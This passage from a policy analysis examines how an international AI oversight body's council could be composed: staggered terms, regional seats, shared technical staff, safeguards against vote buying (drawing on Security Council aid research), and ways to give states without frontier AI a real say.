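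Drafters should stagger the terms, whatever length they choose. The Security Council replaces five of its ten elected members each year, so the other five can pass on what they know. With three-year terms, only about a third of the elected seats would change each year, so more members with experience would remain.

For an AI body, three-year terms with one possible re-election seem better than the Council's rule, if the body also has regional shares and a shared staff. A state that has learned how inspectors verify a training run should be able to use that knowledge for more than a year. However, longer terms and re-election give fewer states a turn, so a body that mainly sets broad principles could reasonably keep two-year terms.

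### Regions or technical ability

Regional quotas spread seats widely but don't ensure that members understand the subject. If seats depended on technical ability, members would understand it, but most seats would go to rich countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches. Each region has a fixed number of seats on its 41-member Executive Council, and some of those seats normally go to the states in the region with the largest chemical industries. Three of Africa's nine seats are assigned this way, as are five of the ten seats for Western Europe and others.

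An AI treaty could similarly reserve some of each region's seats for states with large data centres, a chip industry or a capable national testing institute. The remaining seats would be open to any state in the region. Ranking states within a region is easier than ranking the whole world, and states would have less reason to build up computing power to qualify, since they would only be competing with their neighbours for an ordinary vote.

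Small states also bring interests that a technical test would miss. Trinidad and Tobago, which won its seat unopposed in June 2026, made the security effects of AI one of three campaign priorities and called for small island states to help write the rules.

### Shared staff and access to secrets

A shared technical staff would help elected members more than any change in their terms. The body could employ engineers who serve all the elected members and stay longer than any elected member's term. They would explain inspection reports, check claims by the leading AI states, and help draft proposals. The regular budget should fund them so that they don't depend on donors. Recruiting them would be difficult because most people with experience of training frontier models work for American or Chinese companies. For the same reason, the staff would need strict rules on outside pay and later employment.

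These engineers would be of little use without access to what the inspectors find. Some of it should stay secret, because a thief could use a model's weights to run it, and a full account of a system's hacking abilities could help attackers. But a member can vote on whether a developer broke a limit without seeing the weights or that account. It needs the amount of computing used, the test results, the inspectors' reasoning and any disagreement among them.

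The charter could therefore set two levels of access. Every council member would receive the same report at the same time, with the evidence needed for the decision. A small group of vetted staff, including some chosen by the elected members, would examine the restricted material on site and certify that the report described it fairly. This would reduce the information gap between elected and permanent members, though some of it would remain because permanent members have their own intelligence agencies.

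### An elected council or an invitation

If Anyone Builds It published a draft treaty in September 2025 with an Executive Council modelled closely on the Security Council, but without the veto. Two months later, the draft by Scher and colleagues replaced that body with a council of the United States and China.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
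| Role of other states | Elect ten members for two years, half of them each year | Join discussions if the council selects them |
| Voting | One vote each, usually by simple majority | Both must agree |
| Choosing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | Both must agree |
| Budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay |

The elected members would have far more power under the September draft than they have at the UN. Eight of them could order an inspection in the United States or China against the votes of all five permanent members. All ten together could appoint or dismiss the Director-General. If the council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority could keep the Director-General's emergency changes in force beyond thirty days, so no single state could end them by blocking consensus.

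Choosing the head of the body may be the elected members' most valuable vote. At the UN, any permanent member can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, but the elected members cast two-thirds of the votes in the Council's informal polls and help candidates gain momentum, according to the Global Observatory's *The Votes That Make a Secretary-General* (2026). The September draft would let the elected members choose the winner.

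Article III, which sets up the council, requires ten members for a quorum. If the five permanent members stayed away, the council could meet only if all ten elected members attended, so a boycott could serve as a veto. The article also does not say whether approving inspections takes a majority of all fifteen members, which is eight, or of those voting, which could be six at a meeting of ten. It sets no limit on re-election and says only that elected seats should follow "equitable geographic representation", leaving the details to an annex.

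The larger difficulty is that Washington and Beijing would have to accept inspections that neither had voted for. The November draft avoids that problem by letting the two governments invite other parties to discussions and give them relevant sensitive information. The council could then bring in whichever states know most about a given problem, and the invited parties might receive more information than the elected members of the Security Council did about Iraq in 2002.

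An invited state has much less influence than an elected one, even when it is well briefed. The council chooses which states to invite and what to show them, so it can leave out critics. An invited state has no vote that the council needs, so the two governments can record a unanimous decision without it. It also cannot use the presidency or a committee to press an issue that neither government wants to discuss.

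If the United States and China insist on deciding alone, other states could still ask for non-voting seats that rotate by region, with set terms and a right to see the same papers. The states holding these seats could propose agenda items and publish dissents, and the council could not replace them for doing so because it would not have chosen them.

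## Keep votes from being bought

A government that needs an elected member's vote can offer it something in return or threaten to take something away. On 29 November 1990 the Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Yemen voted against, and the US Secretary of State, James Baker, told Yemen's ambassador that it was "the most expensive 'no' vote you have ever cast". *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) takes the remark from an interview with John Bolton, who worked for Baker at the time. The United States cut its aid to Yemen. China abstained, which let the resolution pass, and a US congressman said that the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards.

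Stories like these don't show how common the practice is, so researchers have compared records of aid and loans with the list of Council members.

### Aid to elected members

Kuziemko and Werker studied US economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country's aid in the years it sat on the Council with its aid in other years, because well-connected countries may be more likely both to win a seat and to receive aid. After allowing for worldwide and regional trends, they found that aid was 59% higher during a term, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

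The increase also varied with world events, which is better evidence. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members that served in the quietest third of years got no extra aid, while those that served in the busiest third got about 170% more. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so which of them serve in an important year is largely luck.

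The timing also points to the seat itself. The table shows how far aid differed from a country's usual level.

| Year | US aid | UN development aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

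If a seat merely drew attention to a country's poverty, aid should have stayed high afterwards. If the country was becoming more influential anyway, aid should have started to rise before the election. The individual estimates are rough, and only those for US aid in the election year and both kinds of aid in the second year differ significantly from zero at even the 10% level.

The 170% figure depends on how Kuziemko and Werker treated the nearly one-quarter of yearly records that showed no US economic aid. Because their method uses logarithms, they entered those years as one dollar, so a country that went from nothing to a modest grant counted as an enormous rise. When they dropped the years without aid, the increase in important years fell to about 40%, and members in quiet years received about 41% less than usual. That check leaves out countries whose seat brought them aid for the first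 time, so the true increase in important years probably lies somewhere between 40% and 170%. Votes still seem to have been worth more in a crisis, but 170% is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

The results for the UN's own development agencies are weaker. Members received 8% more overall, which could easily be chance, and 53% more in important years, which probably wasn't. Among the five largest agencies, only UNICEF, the children's fund, showed a clear effect, giving members 63% more in important years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors can earmark contributions for particular projects, so the extra money may have come from the United States.

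For a typical developing country, a Security Council seat brought an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In important years, it brought an extra $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. These sums are small for the United States but large for a poor government.

### Payment for loyal votes

Higher aid during a term doesn't prove that anyone bought a vote, since Kuziemko and Werker did not look at how members voted. Dreher and colleagues did, using 36,550 individual votes cast between 1946 and 2015. To study aid and loans from 1960 onwards, they split elected members into those that sided with the United States on every vote in a year and those that disagreed at least once, and compared both groups with countries not on the Council.

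| Money received | Always voted with the United States | Disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| US development aid | +42% | +1% |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% |

All three increases for the loyal members are statistically significant, while none of the figures for the other members are. For World Bank loans, though, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

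Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States seems to have rewarded its friends and its critics differently for their votes. When countries that already received US aid voted with Washington, their aid increased, but their loans showed no clear increase. When countries that had received no US aid voted with Washington, their US aid did not increase, but their IMF loans rose by more than 200% and their World Bank loans by more than 150%. The proposed explanation is that Congress and voters would notice a sudden grant to an unfriendly government, while few people follow the decisions of the multilateral lenders.

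US aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when Tanzania joined the Council in 1975. The country was politically non-aligned but often voted with Washington in the General Assembly. Ecuador served in 1991 and 1992 under a president critical of the United States. US aid fell, but World Bank lending rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. Ecuador abstained on two resolutions about Iraq and backed the American position on twelve others.

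The same test showed no link between votes and loans at two lenders where the United States has little or no control, the Islamic Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. That makes it less likely that countries that voted with the United States were simply better borrowers.

The main weakness of this evidence is that governments choose how to vote. A government that is moving closer to Washington for its own reasons may both vote with it more and receive more aid from it. Dreher and colleagues controlled for each country's voting in the General Assembly, and the results held, but they accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. Ignoring how members voted, membership was associated with only 18% more US aid in their data, less than a third of Kuziemko and Werker's figure. The two studies cover different years, and the later one leaves out military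 aid.

### Easier terms and more projects

A lender can also favour a country by attaching fewer conditions to its loans. The IMF lends on condition that governments change their policies, for example by cutting a budget deficit. Dreher and colleagues examined up to 314 IMF loan programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that elected members of the Security Council faced about 30% fewer conditions, roughly five and a half instead of the usual eight.

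The result is weaker in some respects. Members' conditions covered nearly as many policy areas as other countries' conditions did. The effect disappeared for the standard loans, which mostly go to middle-income countries, when the researchers included only countries with full economic data. Members also faced more conditions on how they ran the public sector, and these may be easier to evade.

Kenya's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a particular country's votes were bought. Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions in 1997 and 1998. Its IMF programme averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with between 3.75 and 5.25 in its other programmes. But the programme began in March 1996, seven months before the General Assembly elected Kenya to the Council. The IMF may have known that Kenya was Africa's likely candidate, since regional groups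 often choose candidates early, or the light terms may have been unrelated to the Council.

The World Bank seems to have responded with more projects. *Development Aid and International Politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009), a study of 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that elected members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans. That is compatible with the 51% increase in total World Bank lending to loyal voters, because extra projects of ordinary size raise the total.

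The most direct challenge to this research is Copelovitch and Powers (2021), *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, which argues that scholars have exaggerated American control of IMF lending. The usual finding that friends of the United States get better treatment relies on measuring friendship by votes in the General Assembly. When Copelovitch and Powers used shared treaty memberships instead, countries less aligned with the United States were more likely to get loans and got larger ones. The average position of the IMF's five largest shareholders explained lending about as well as the American position alone.

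Copelovitch and Powers did not set out to test the link between Council membership and IMF lending, but their models include membership. Sitting on the Council the year before made no difference to whether a country got a new IMF loan or to how large it was, but it was associated with fewer conditions in six of their eight models. Dreher and colleagues also found no increase in IMF loans for members as a whole, only for loyal members, whom Copelovitch and Powers did not examine separately.

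Their practical objections are harder to answer. A country has to apply for an IMF loan, the process can take six months or more, and the United States cannot approve one by itself. A close ally should also vote with the United States without payment. That last objection is the weakest, since an ally can still dislike a particular resolution, and Washington values unanimity. But the delay makes it hard to see how an IMF loan could buy a vote called at short notice. The evidence of vote buying is therefore stronger for direct US aid and softer IMF terms than for bigger IMF loans.

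### Whether the money harms the countries that get it

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, found that elected members fared worse than countries that were not elected, despite the windfall. Over the two years of a term and the two years after it, their economies shrank by 3.5% relative to those of the other countries. They also became less democratic and restricted their press more. The damage was worst in countries that were not already democracies.

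*Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009), their earlier version, explains the method by comparison with hospitals. Hospital patients are more likely to die than other people because they were already ill, and countries that get aid may similarly do badly because they were already struggling. Election to the Council gives some countries easier access to money for reasons that have little to do with their economies. In their tests, a country's population was the only reliable predictor of election.

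Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, accepted that members did badly but doubted that aid was the cause, because members whose aid had not risen also did badly. They suggested that a seat might free a government from fear of international punishment, or that the selection of members is biased in a way researchers have missed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013), in *Aid*, replied that aid is only one kind of easy money, and that loans also serve as bribes. Such money lets leaders reward their supporters without raising taxes.

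The argument is unresolved. Hidden bias in selection would seriously weaken studies that compare members with other countries. It would matter less for Kuziemko and Werker, who compared each country with itself over time and found no rise in aid before the election.

### What members of an AI body would want

Members of an AI oversight body would need things besides loans. A government without frontier AI might want licences to buy advanced chips, access to the best models for its hospitals or army, or a large data centre that brings investment and jobs. It might also want protection. Smith and Vreeland (2023) argue in *UN Security Council membership* that elected members win the attention and protection of the great powers and are therefore less likely to be attacked.

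These benefits would be easier to trade for votes than aid is. A government can grant or refuse a chip licence within days and keep its reasons confidential. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Secretary was enough to cut off users worldwide from a model. Because the buyer pays the market price for the chips, a licence needs no funding from a legislature and doesn't appear in a budget. When a private company announces a data centre, its government can deny influencing the choice of country.

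The price of a vote also depends on the voting rule. A state with a veto can protect itself without buying votes. In a fifteen-member council where eight votes can establish a breach of the rules, an accused leading AI state without a veto would have to stop seven other members from voting yes. Removing the veto over findings of breach is still worthwhile, but the charter then has to protect the members that make those findings. The United States and China could both be buyers, since both control access to chips, models and data centres, and a small state might have to choose between their offers.

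### Paying states to join

A charter could offer the same goods openly. States that agree to admit inspectors or not to train frontier models give something up, and it is reasonable to compensate them. This compensation differs from a bribe if every state that meets the conditions receives it under a published formula and no state's share depends on how it votes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises states access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps countries with work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. The agency's Statute bars it from attaching political or military conditions that conflict with the Statute. But voluntary contributions pay for much of the programme, so rich states can still shrink it by giving less.

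Benefits that governments hand out themselves are harder to keep from being used to buy votes. In January 2006 the US ambassador to India, David Mulford, said publicly that a planned deal on civilian nuclear trade would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran at the IAEA's Board. India voted the following week to report Iran to the Security Council. The Indian government rejected any link, and the State Department said Mulford had been speaking for himself. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear equipment let India buy it without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This helped India but weakened the treaty's offer to states that had given up the bomb to get the same access.

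The proposal known as "Intelsat for AGI" has the most specific benefits for states outside an AI project. Forethought would offer them to any country "in good standing", meaning one that has not trained models above the limit without permission and has not attacked members, online or otherwise. Such a country would get:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI products
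- a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a share of the profits

Countries that invest and become members could also buy frontier chips. A country that loses its standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

The profit share comes from the 10% of the project's equity set aside for countries in good standing. Half of that 10% is split equally between countries and half in proportion to population. Suppose all 184 UN members other than the nine founders qualify, with about 7.45 billion people between them. Each country would get 5% divided by 184, or 0.027% of the equity, from the equal half. The population half would add a little for Barbados and much more for India.

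| | Barbados | India |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 283,000 | about 1.46 billion |
| From the equal half | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| From the population half | 0.0002% | 0.98% |
| Total share of profits | 0.027% | 1.01% |
| Income if profits were $100 billion a year | $27 million | $1 billion |
| Income per person | about $97 | about $0.69 |

India would get 37 times as much as Barbados in total, but each Barbadian would get about 140 times as much as each Indian. The half split equally among states makes the offer worthwhile for small states, which would otherwise get almost nothing. On these figures, Barbados would receive more each year than the typical Council member gained in extra US aid, without having to vote for anything. But the $100 billion is only an illustration, and the project might make no profit for years while it paid for its training runs, so access to models would probably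 matter more at first.

The weak point in the formula is that members vote on who is in good standing. The draft treaty makes this a major decision, so the United States could block it alone. If a country has good standing until two-thirds vote to remove it, the United States could protect any country from losing its benefits. If a country needs a two-thirds vote to obtain good standing, the United States could indefinitely deny it a payment that would otherwise be automatic.

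If countries that lose their standing forfeit their shares to the rest, other governments profit from a finding against them. If China lost its standing, for example, India's share would rise from 1.01% to about 1.24%. The charter should put forfeited shares into a reserve instead. It should also presume good standing, list the breaches that end it, and have the technical staff decide whether one has occurred, with an appeal to the full membership.

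### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to publish what members receive. The charter could require leading AI states to register every chip licence, model-access agreement, large data centre and security agreement involving a council member, from the year before its election until two years after its term. Publication made the research on the IMF possible, because until 1999 its loan agreements stayed secret for years and scholars could not compare the terms systematically. The register would also have to cover payments through development banks, because the United States seems to have paid its less friendly partners that way. Companies would object that licences reveal their business plans, but the body could publish totals for each country and show auditors the details.

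A charter could also fix each member's share of the benefits the body distributes for the member's whole term, except when the member commits a breach listed in the charter. This would protect members from threats to cut their share as well as offers to raise it. A government could still offer a member its own chips in exchange for a vote.

Drafters should not rely on longer terms to prevent vote buying, though three-year terms have other advantages. Longer terms are sometimes suggested because a member with more time has less need to sell its votes quickly. They work well for judges, whose personal careers are at stake, but a government that needs chips will still need them in its fifth year, and the buyer will have more votes to buy from it. Almost every term on the Council has lasted two years, so there is too little evidence from the Council to tell whether longer ones would help.

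Grouping votes makes some outcomes harder to buy and others easier. In a fifteen-member council that decides by eight votes, five permanent members who agree with each other need to win over three of the ten elected members. Under chambered voting, with the elected members as a separate chamber, the permanent members would need six. But an accused permanent member could then block a finding by getting only five elected members to withhold their votes, instead of seven other members of the whole council. A region that votes as a bloc has a similar weakness. If two of its three members can commit all three votes, a buyer needs to win over only two to get all three. If all three must agree, a buyer can stop the region from casting its votes by winning over one.

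A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy because the buyer cannot check how each member voted. The General Assembly elects Council members by secret ballot, yet Uzonyi found that more generous donors win more often, so secrecy does not make gifts useless. A buyer can also promise to reward every member if the vote goes its way. In a council of fifteen, a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, and after a close one a buyer can try to guess.

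Secrecy would also keep citizens from knowing whether their government had voted to excuse a dangerous training run. The states that elected a member could not judge its record, and researchers could not compare loans with votes the way Dreher and colleagues did. A government that voted honestly against a great power could not prove it to its own public. A secret ballot is reasonable for choosing the head of the body, because members are judging a person and may have to work with the winner. Votes on rules and breaches should be public.

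The strongest protection is probably to reduce the number of votes worth buying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a state would have to win over about thirty governments in twelve hours to stop a surprise inspection. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors' findings stand unless a large majority overturned them. A state might then try to buy influence over the inspectors instead, but a charter can control their pay and later employment much more easily than it can control a government's foreign policy.

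### Signs that someone is buying

Research on the Council suggests that auditors checking the register should grow more suspicious if a member's benefits increase after its election and fall when its term ends, if the increase is larger in years with important votes, and if it goes only to members that vote with the supplier. The evidence would be stronger if suppliers that the leading AI state does not control showed no such pattern. A single increase in chips or investment proves little, because countries grow and companies expand. Auditors should also track how long licence applications take, since a government can reward a vote by approving an application it has delayed.

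It would take a long time to show statistically whether votes were being bought. Kuziemko and Werker had data on about 325 country-years of Council membership, and their main estimate was still imprecise. An AI body with ten elected seats would need more than thirty years to produce as many. Until then, auditors would have to investigate individual cases, such as a licence that was delayed for two years and then granted the week after a vote. They would need the power to request the paperwork from both governments and to make any refusal public.

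## Give states without frontier AI a real say

Safeguards against vote buying only help states that have a vote. Only a few of the UN's 193 members build frontier AI, and several current proposals would leave most of the others out of the decisions. The usual argument for including them is that a body becomes more legitimate as more states take part. Research on the Security Council only partly supports that argument. Governments often complain about how the Council makes decisions, but it is less clear that more seats would satisfy them.

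### Whether wider membership brings legitimacy

Supporters of a larger Council say that its outdated membership makes governments doubt its right to decide, and that new members would restore its authority. Most governments in the reform debate want to change the membership or the veto. *A Review of the Academic Debate about United Nations Security Council Reform* (Winther, 2020) reports that academics have moved towards proposing changes to the Council's working methods, such as how openly it deals with non-members.

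*United Nations Security Council Reform* (Nadin, 2014) reports that Ian Hurd, a political scientist at Northwestern University, sees little evidence that adding permanent members would automatically make the Council more legitimate. Nadin adds that a new permanent member would represent only itself, whatever region it came from, and that small states fear six more permanent members would squeeze them out. But in a panel discussion covered by Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series Part IV The Security Council*, Hurd also linked the Council's unrepresentative membership to a lack of fairness, which can erode legitimacy. An international body may therefore lose authority because it is unfair, and adding members may not restore it.

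Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability*, explains how an unrepresentative body can have authority. Since the 1991 Gulf War, governments have acted as if using force without the Council's approval would harm their interests. Voeten sees that approval as the product of an agreement among elites. Other states cannot easily stop the United States from going to war, but they can punish it if they respond together, which requires a shared idea of when it has gone too far. Council votes provide that shared idea. If the Council approves a war, other states can expect that it has limits the other major powers accept, and if not, they know that others may resist it too. On this view, an AI body needs the agreement of the states that could resist a leading AI state, and a hundred more members would add little to its authority.

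Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, studied what governments say about the Council in the General Assembly's debates on its annual report. They covered every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all. They coded each evaluative statement about the Council as positive or negative and sorted the statements into twelve subjects under three headings: the Council's legal powers, its procedures and its performance. To keep long speeches from dominating, they counted at most one positive and one negative statement per speaker on each subject in a debate. Of the resulting 1,531 statements, 73% were negative, and about two-thirds of the criticism concerned procedures. The table groups some of the smaller subjects.

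| Subject | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 159 | 229 | 41% |
| Carrying out its mandate | 129 | 209 | 38% |
| Accountability to non-members | 73 | 175 | 29% |
| Legal powers (four subjects) | 25 | 124 | 17% |
| Participation in decisions | 14 | 212 | 6% |
| Dominance by great powers | 6 | 115 | 5% |
| Consistency, human rights and restraint of great powers | 2 | 59 | 3% |

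Governments gave the Council some credit for becoming more open, for example by briefing non-members after closed meetings, but almost none for widening participation in decisions, where little had changed. Better working methods therefore seem to earn goodwill without removing complaints about who holds power.

These speeches are imperfect evidence because an average of only 43 states took part in each debate, and governments with grievances have more reason to speak than contented ones. Non-democracies criticised the Council's procedures more than democracies did, and Binder and Heupel suspect that they mainly wanted more influence for themselves. Council members were less critical than other states. Binder and Heupel suggest that serving a term creates some loyalty, but a member that criticises the Council is also criticising its own work. The speeches lend Voeten little support, since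 only three statements faulted the Council for failing to restrain a great power and none praised it for succeeding. Still, governments can rely on the Council's signals even if they resent its procedures.

For *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen's team privately surveyed 722 politicians, officials, editors, business leaders and other influential people in six countries between 2017 and 2019. Respondents rated their own country's influence in the Security Council from 0 to 3 and said how much confidence they had in the Council.

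| Country | Average rating of own country's influence | Respondents with confidence in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2.6 | 73% |
| United States | 2.4 | 55% |
| Germany | 1.0 | 55% |
| South Africa | 0.9 | 33% |
| Philippines | 0.6 | 52% |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 59% |

Brazilians thought their country had the least influence, yet a larger share of Brazilians than Americans had confidence in the Council. Across all respondents, those who thought a body was fair and effective had more confidence in it, while ratings of national influence made no statistically significant difference. Confidence also varied among bodies that give their members equal formal status, with 85% having confidence in the World Health Organization but 54% in the World Trade Organization, the same share as for the Security Council.

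The result is not conclusive. For the Security Council, each extra point of perceived influence was associated with about 48% higher odds of confidence in it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. People may also call an institution fair because they already like it. And the survey left out very small states, which have the most to gain from a guaranteed voice.

An AI body would need more cooperation than Voeten's account implies, because it would rely on many states to report incidents, inspect data centres on their territory and stop smuggled chips. These states would probably accept a small council more readily if it gave reasons, published its evidence and treated them consistently. But these practices would not protect a state from a rule written at its expense, so it would also need some power over the decision.

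### Voice and influence

A state that the body must hear has a voice, but it has influence only if its position can change what the body does. Drafters can check whether a design gives other states influence by asking what the leading AI states would have to do differently if every other member objected.

| Means | Working example | What non-leading states can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
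| Universal assembly beside a small council | Chemical Weapons Convention | Choose the council, approve the budget, give inspectors new tasks | Powerful states can ignore it |
| Several states sharing one seat | International Monetary Fund | Have a vote in daily business through a representative | The largest state may speak for the rest |
| Chambered voting | International Seabed Authority | Block a decision as a group | A leading state may not join |
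| Observer rights | OECD partner countries | Read papers and influence drafts | No vote |
| Bargaining as a bloc | Saudi Arabia at the IMF | Withhold something others need | Most states have little to withhold |

#### An assembly with powers of its own

The UN General Assembly elects the Security Council's rotating members but cannot direct the Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a Conference of all 193 members supervises the smaller Executive Council. In 2018 the Conference voted to let the staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. In November 2023 it declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, on which Russia had sat since the convention took effect.

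An AI assembly could have similar powers. It could elect part of the council, confirm the head of the body, and renew the inspectors' mandate if the council was deadlocked. The United States and China would resist an assembly that could order them to stop a training run, since small states could outvote them without giving up anything themselves. They would have less reason to object if its powers covered only the staff, the budget and the publication of findings. An assembly can still run out of money if its biggest contributors stop paying, so its budget should have some protection, such as a reserve to cover several months of inspections.

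#### Sharing a seat

The IMF's Executive Board has 25 directors for 191 member countries. Seven countries (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia) each have their own director. The other 184 form 18 constituencies, each of which elects one director. That director must cast all of the group's votes together, even when its members disagree.

Barbados belongs to a constituency with Canada, Ireland and nine other Caribbean Community countries. Canada has about two-thirds of the group's votes and supplies the director, while the ten Caribbean Community countries together have roughly 13%. The Caribbean countries get early access to the Board's business and a colleague in the director's office, but if they disagreed with Canada, their votes would still be recorded on Canada's side. African constituencies share power more evenly by rotating the director's post.

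A constituency system would suit an AI council because every state would be represented. If the United States and China each had their own seat on a fifteen-member council, the other 191 UN members could share the remaining thirteen, with about fifteen states to a seat. If those states took turns individually instead, each could wait decades for a seat. The charter should require each group to rotate its representative, let that person split the group's vote, and publish any dissent within the group.

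Sharing seats may also work better than adding them. Gould and Rablen (2016) used voting power calculations to compare eleven proposals for reforming the Security Council. Only two, having the European Union act as a single member and weakening the veto, consistently improved both equity and efficiency.

#### Chambered voting at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority's Council has 36 members in five groups. Three groups have four members each: large consumers of seabed minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. A fourth has six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states. The other eighteen seats are meant to balance regional representation across the whole Council.

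The Council tries for consensus first. Without it, substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one chamber can block them. Each of the three groups of four is a chamber, and the developing countries from the other two groups form a fourth. Three large consumers can therefore block a rule, and so can a majority of the developing-country chamber. But when the Authority's technical commission recommends approving a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it.

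An AI council could have chambers for leading AI states, suppliers of chips and energy, and everyone else. The exact wording of the council's rules would matter a lot. The table assumes a fifteen-member council in which every member votes.

| Chamber | Members | Needed to block if a majority of each chamber must approve | Needed to block if a majority of a chamber must object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI states | 2 | 1 | 2 |
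| Suppliers | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Other states | 9 | 5 | 5 |

With only two leading AI states, the first wording gives each a veto, while the second, which the Seabed Authority uses, lets them block a rule only if both oppose it. Washington and Beijing would presumably insist on the first. Under either wording, five of the nine other states could stop a rule, such as one that permanently reserved frontier training for today's developers. Chambers are better kept for making rules, because they make it easier to block a finding of breach by buying off states.

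The United States did much to shape this design but has never joined. President Ronald Reagan rejected the original 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because its seabed rules did not guarantee the United States influence and required mining companies to sell their technology. A 1994 agreement dropped the technology requirement, introduced the chambers and reserved a consumer seat for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, which was the United States. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they opposed it, enough to block the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under an American law, including permits for areas beyond any state's jurisdiction.

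A voting rule that satisfies American negotiators can still fail in the Senate, and an AI treaty would also need the Senate's approval. It would help if the other members could enforce the rules without the United States, for instance by barring uninspected models from their markets, but few would willingly give up the best models.

The Seabed Authority also shows how much a single small member can do with a procedural right. In 2021 Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people, invoked a clause that gave the Authority's Council two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The Council missed the deadline, but the request pushed mining to the top of its agenda. Nauru was sponsoring a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company that stood to benefit. An AI developer could likewise use a small state's procedural rights, so a charter should require members to disclose any company interest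 behind a request.

#### Observers

Many international organisations let non-members attend as observers, partners or associates. Hofmann et al. (2023) argue in *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* that these states can substantially influence an organisation's work. For example, without being a member, India contributed to standards on taxation and corporate governance at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

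Observers influence technical work most, because a good argument or useful data can change a draft before anyone votes. They have less influence when the dispute is over money. Many developing countries took part in the OECD's talks on taxing multinational companies but were unhappy with the results. In November 2023 African states led a 125 to 48 vote in a General Assembly committee to start negotiating a UN tax convention instead. They could do that because they had votes in this other forum.

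Observer rights are a reasonable minimum for an AI body's standards and testing work. Observers should be able to read the body's papers, submit evidence and get written answers to their objections. These rights are no substitute for a vote on who may train a model or receive chips.

#### Bargaining with what a state controls

States without a vote can sometimes get one by withholding something valuable. Saudi Arabia gained its own IMF director in 1978, after its oil revenue had made it one of the Fund's largest lenders. The clearest candidates to use this kind of leverage in AI are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the four chip-supplying states with founding seats in Forethought's plan. Gulf states could withhold energy and capital, and the European Union and India could withhold access to their large markets.

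Such power is hard to use. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, after pressure from the United States, and neither publicly gained a say in American AI policy in return. Machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence, so a supplier that resists alone may lose more than it gains. A bloc would be stronger if its members agreed beforehand on a short list of demands, such as seats, inspection reports and secure access to models, and promised not to sign separately.

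Market power has a mixed record too. The EU's data protection law influenced companies and governments far beyond Europe because companies had to comply to do business there. Its AI Act has not yet had a similar effect, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Most states have neither a vital supplier nor a large market, so they would depend on the bloc to speak for them. Members of the African Union or the Caribbean Community could negotiate together, but a promise of computing power to one member could split them.

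### What already exists

The UN's scientific panel gives states that don't lead in AI some control over who assesses it. Its forty experts took office on 12 February 2026, after Guterres recommended a list chosen for expertise and for geographical and gender balance (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed all forty by 117 votes to 2. The United States, a leading AI state, and Paraguay voted against, but neither had a veto.

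Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the experts on the UN's AI panel. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that a bloc of developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating the experts and a limited role in guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, negotiated for the developing countries. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from steering the panel, yet four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology firms.

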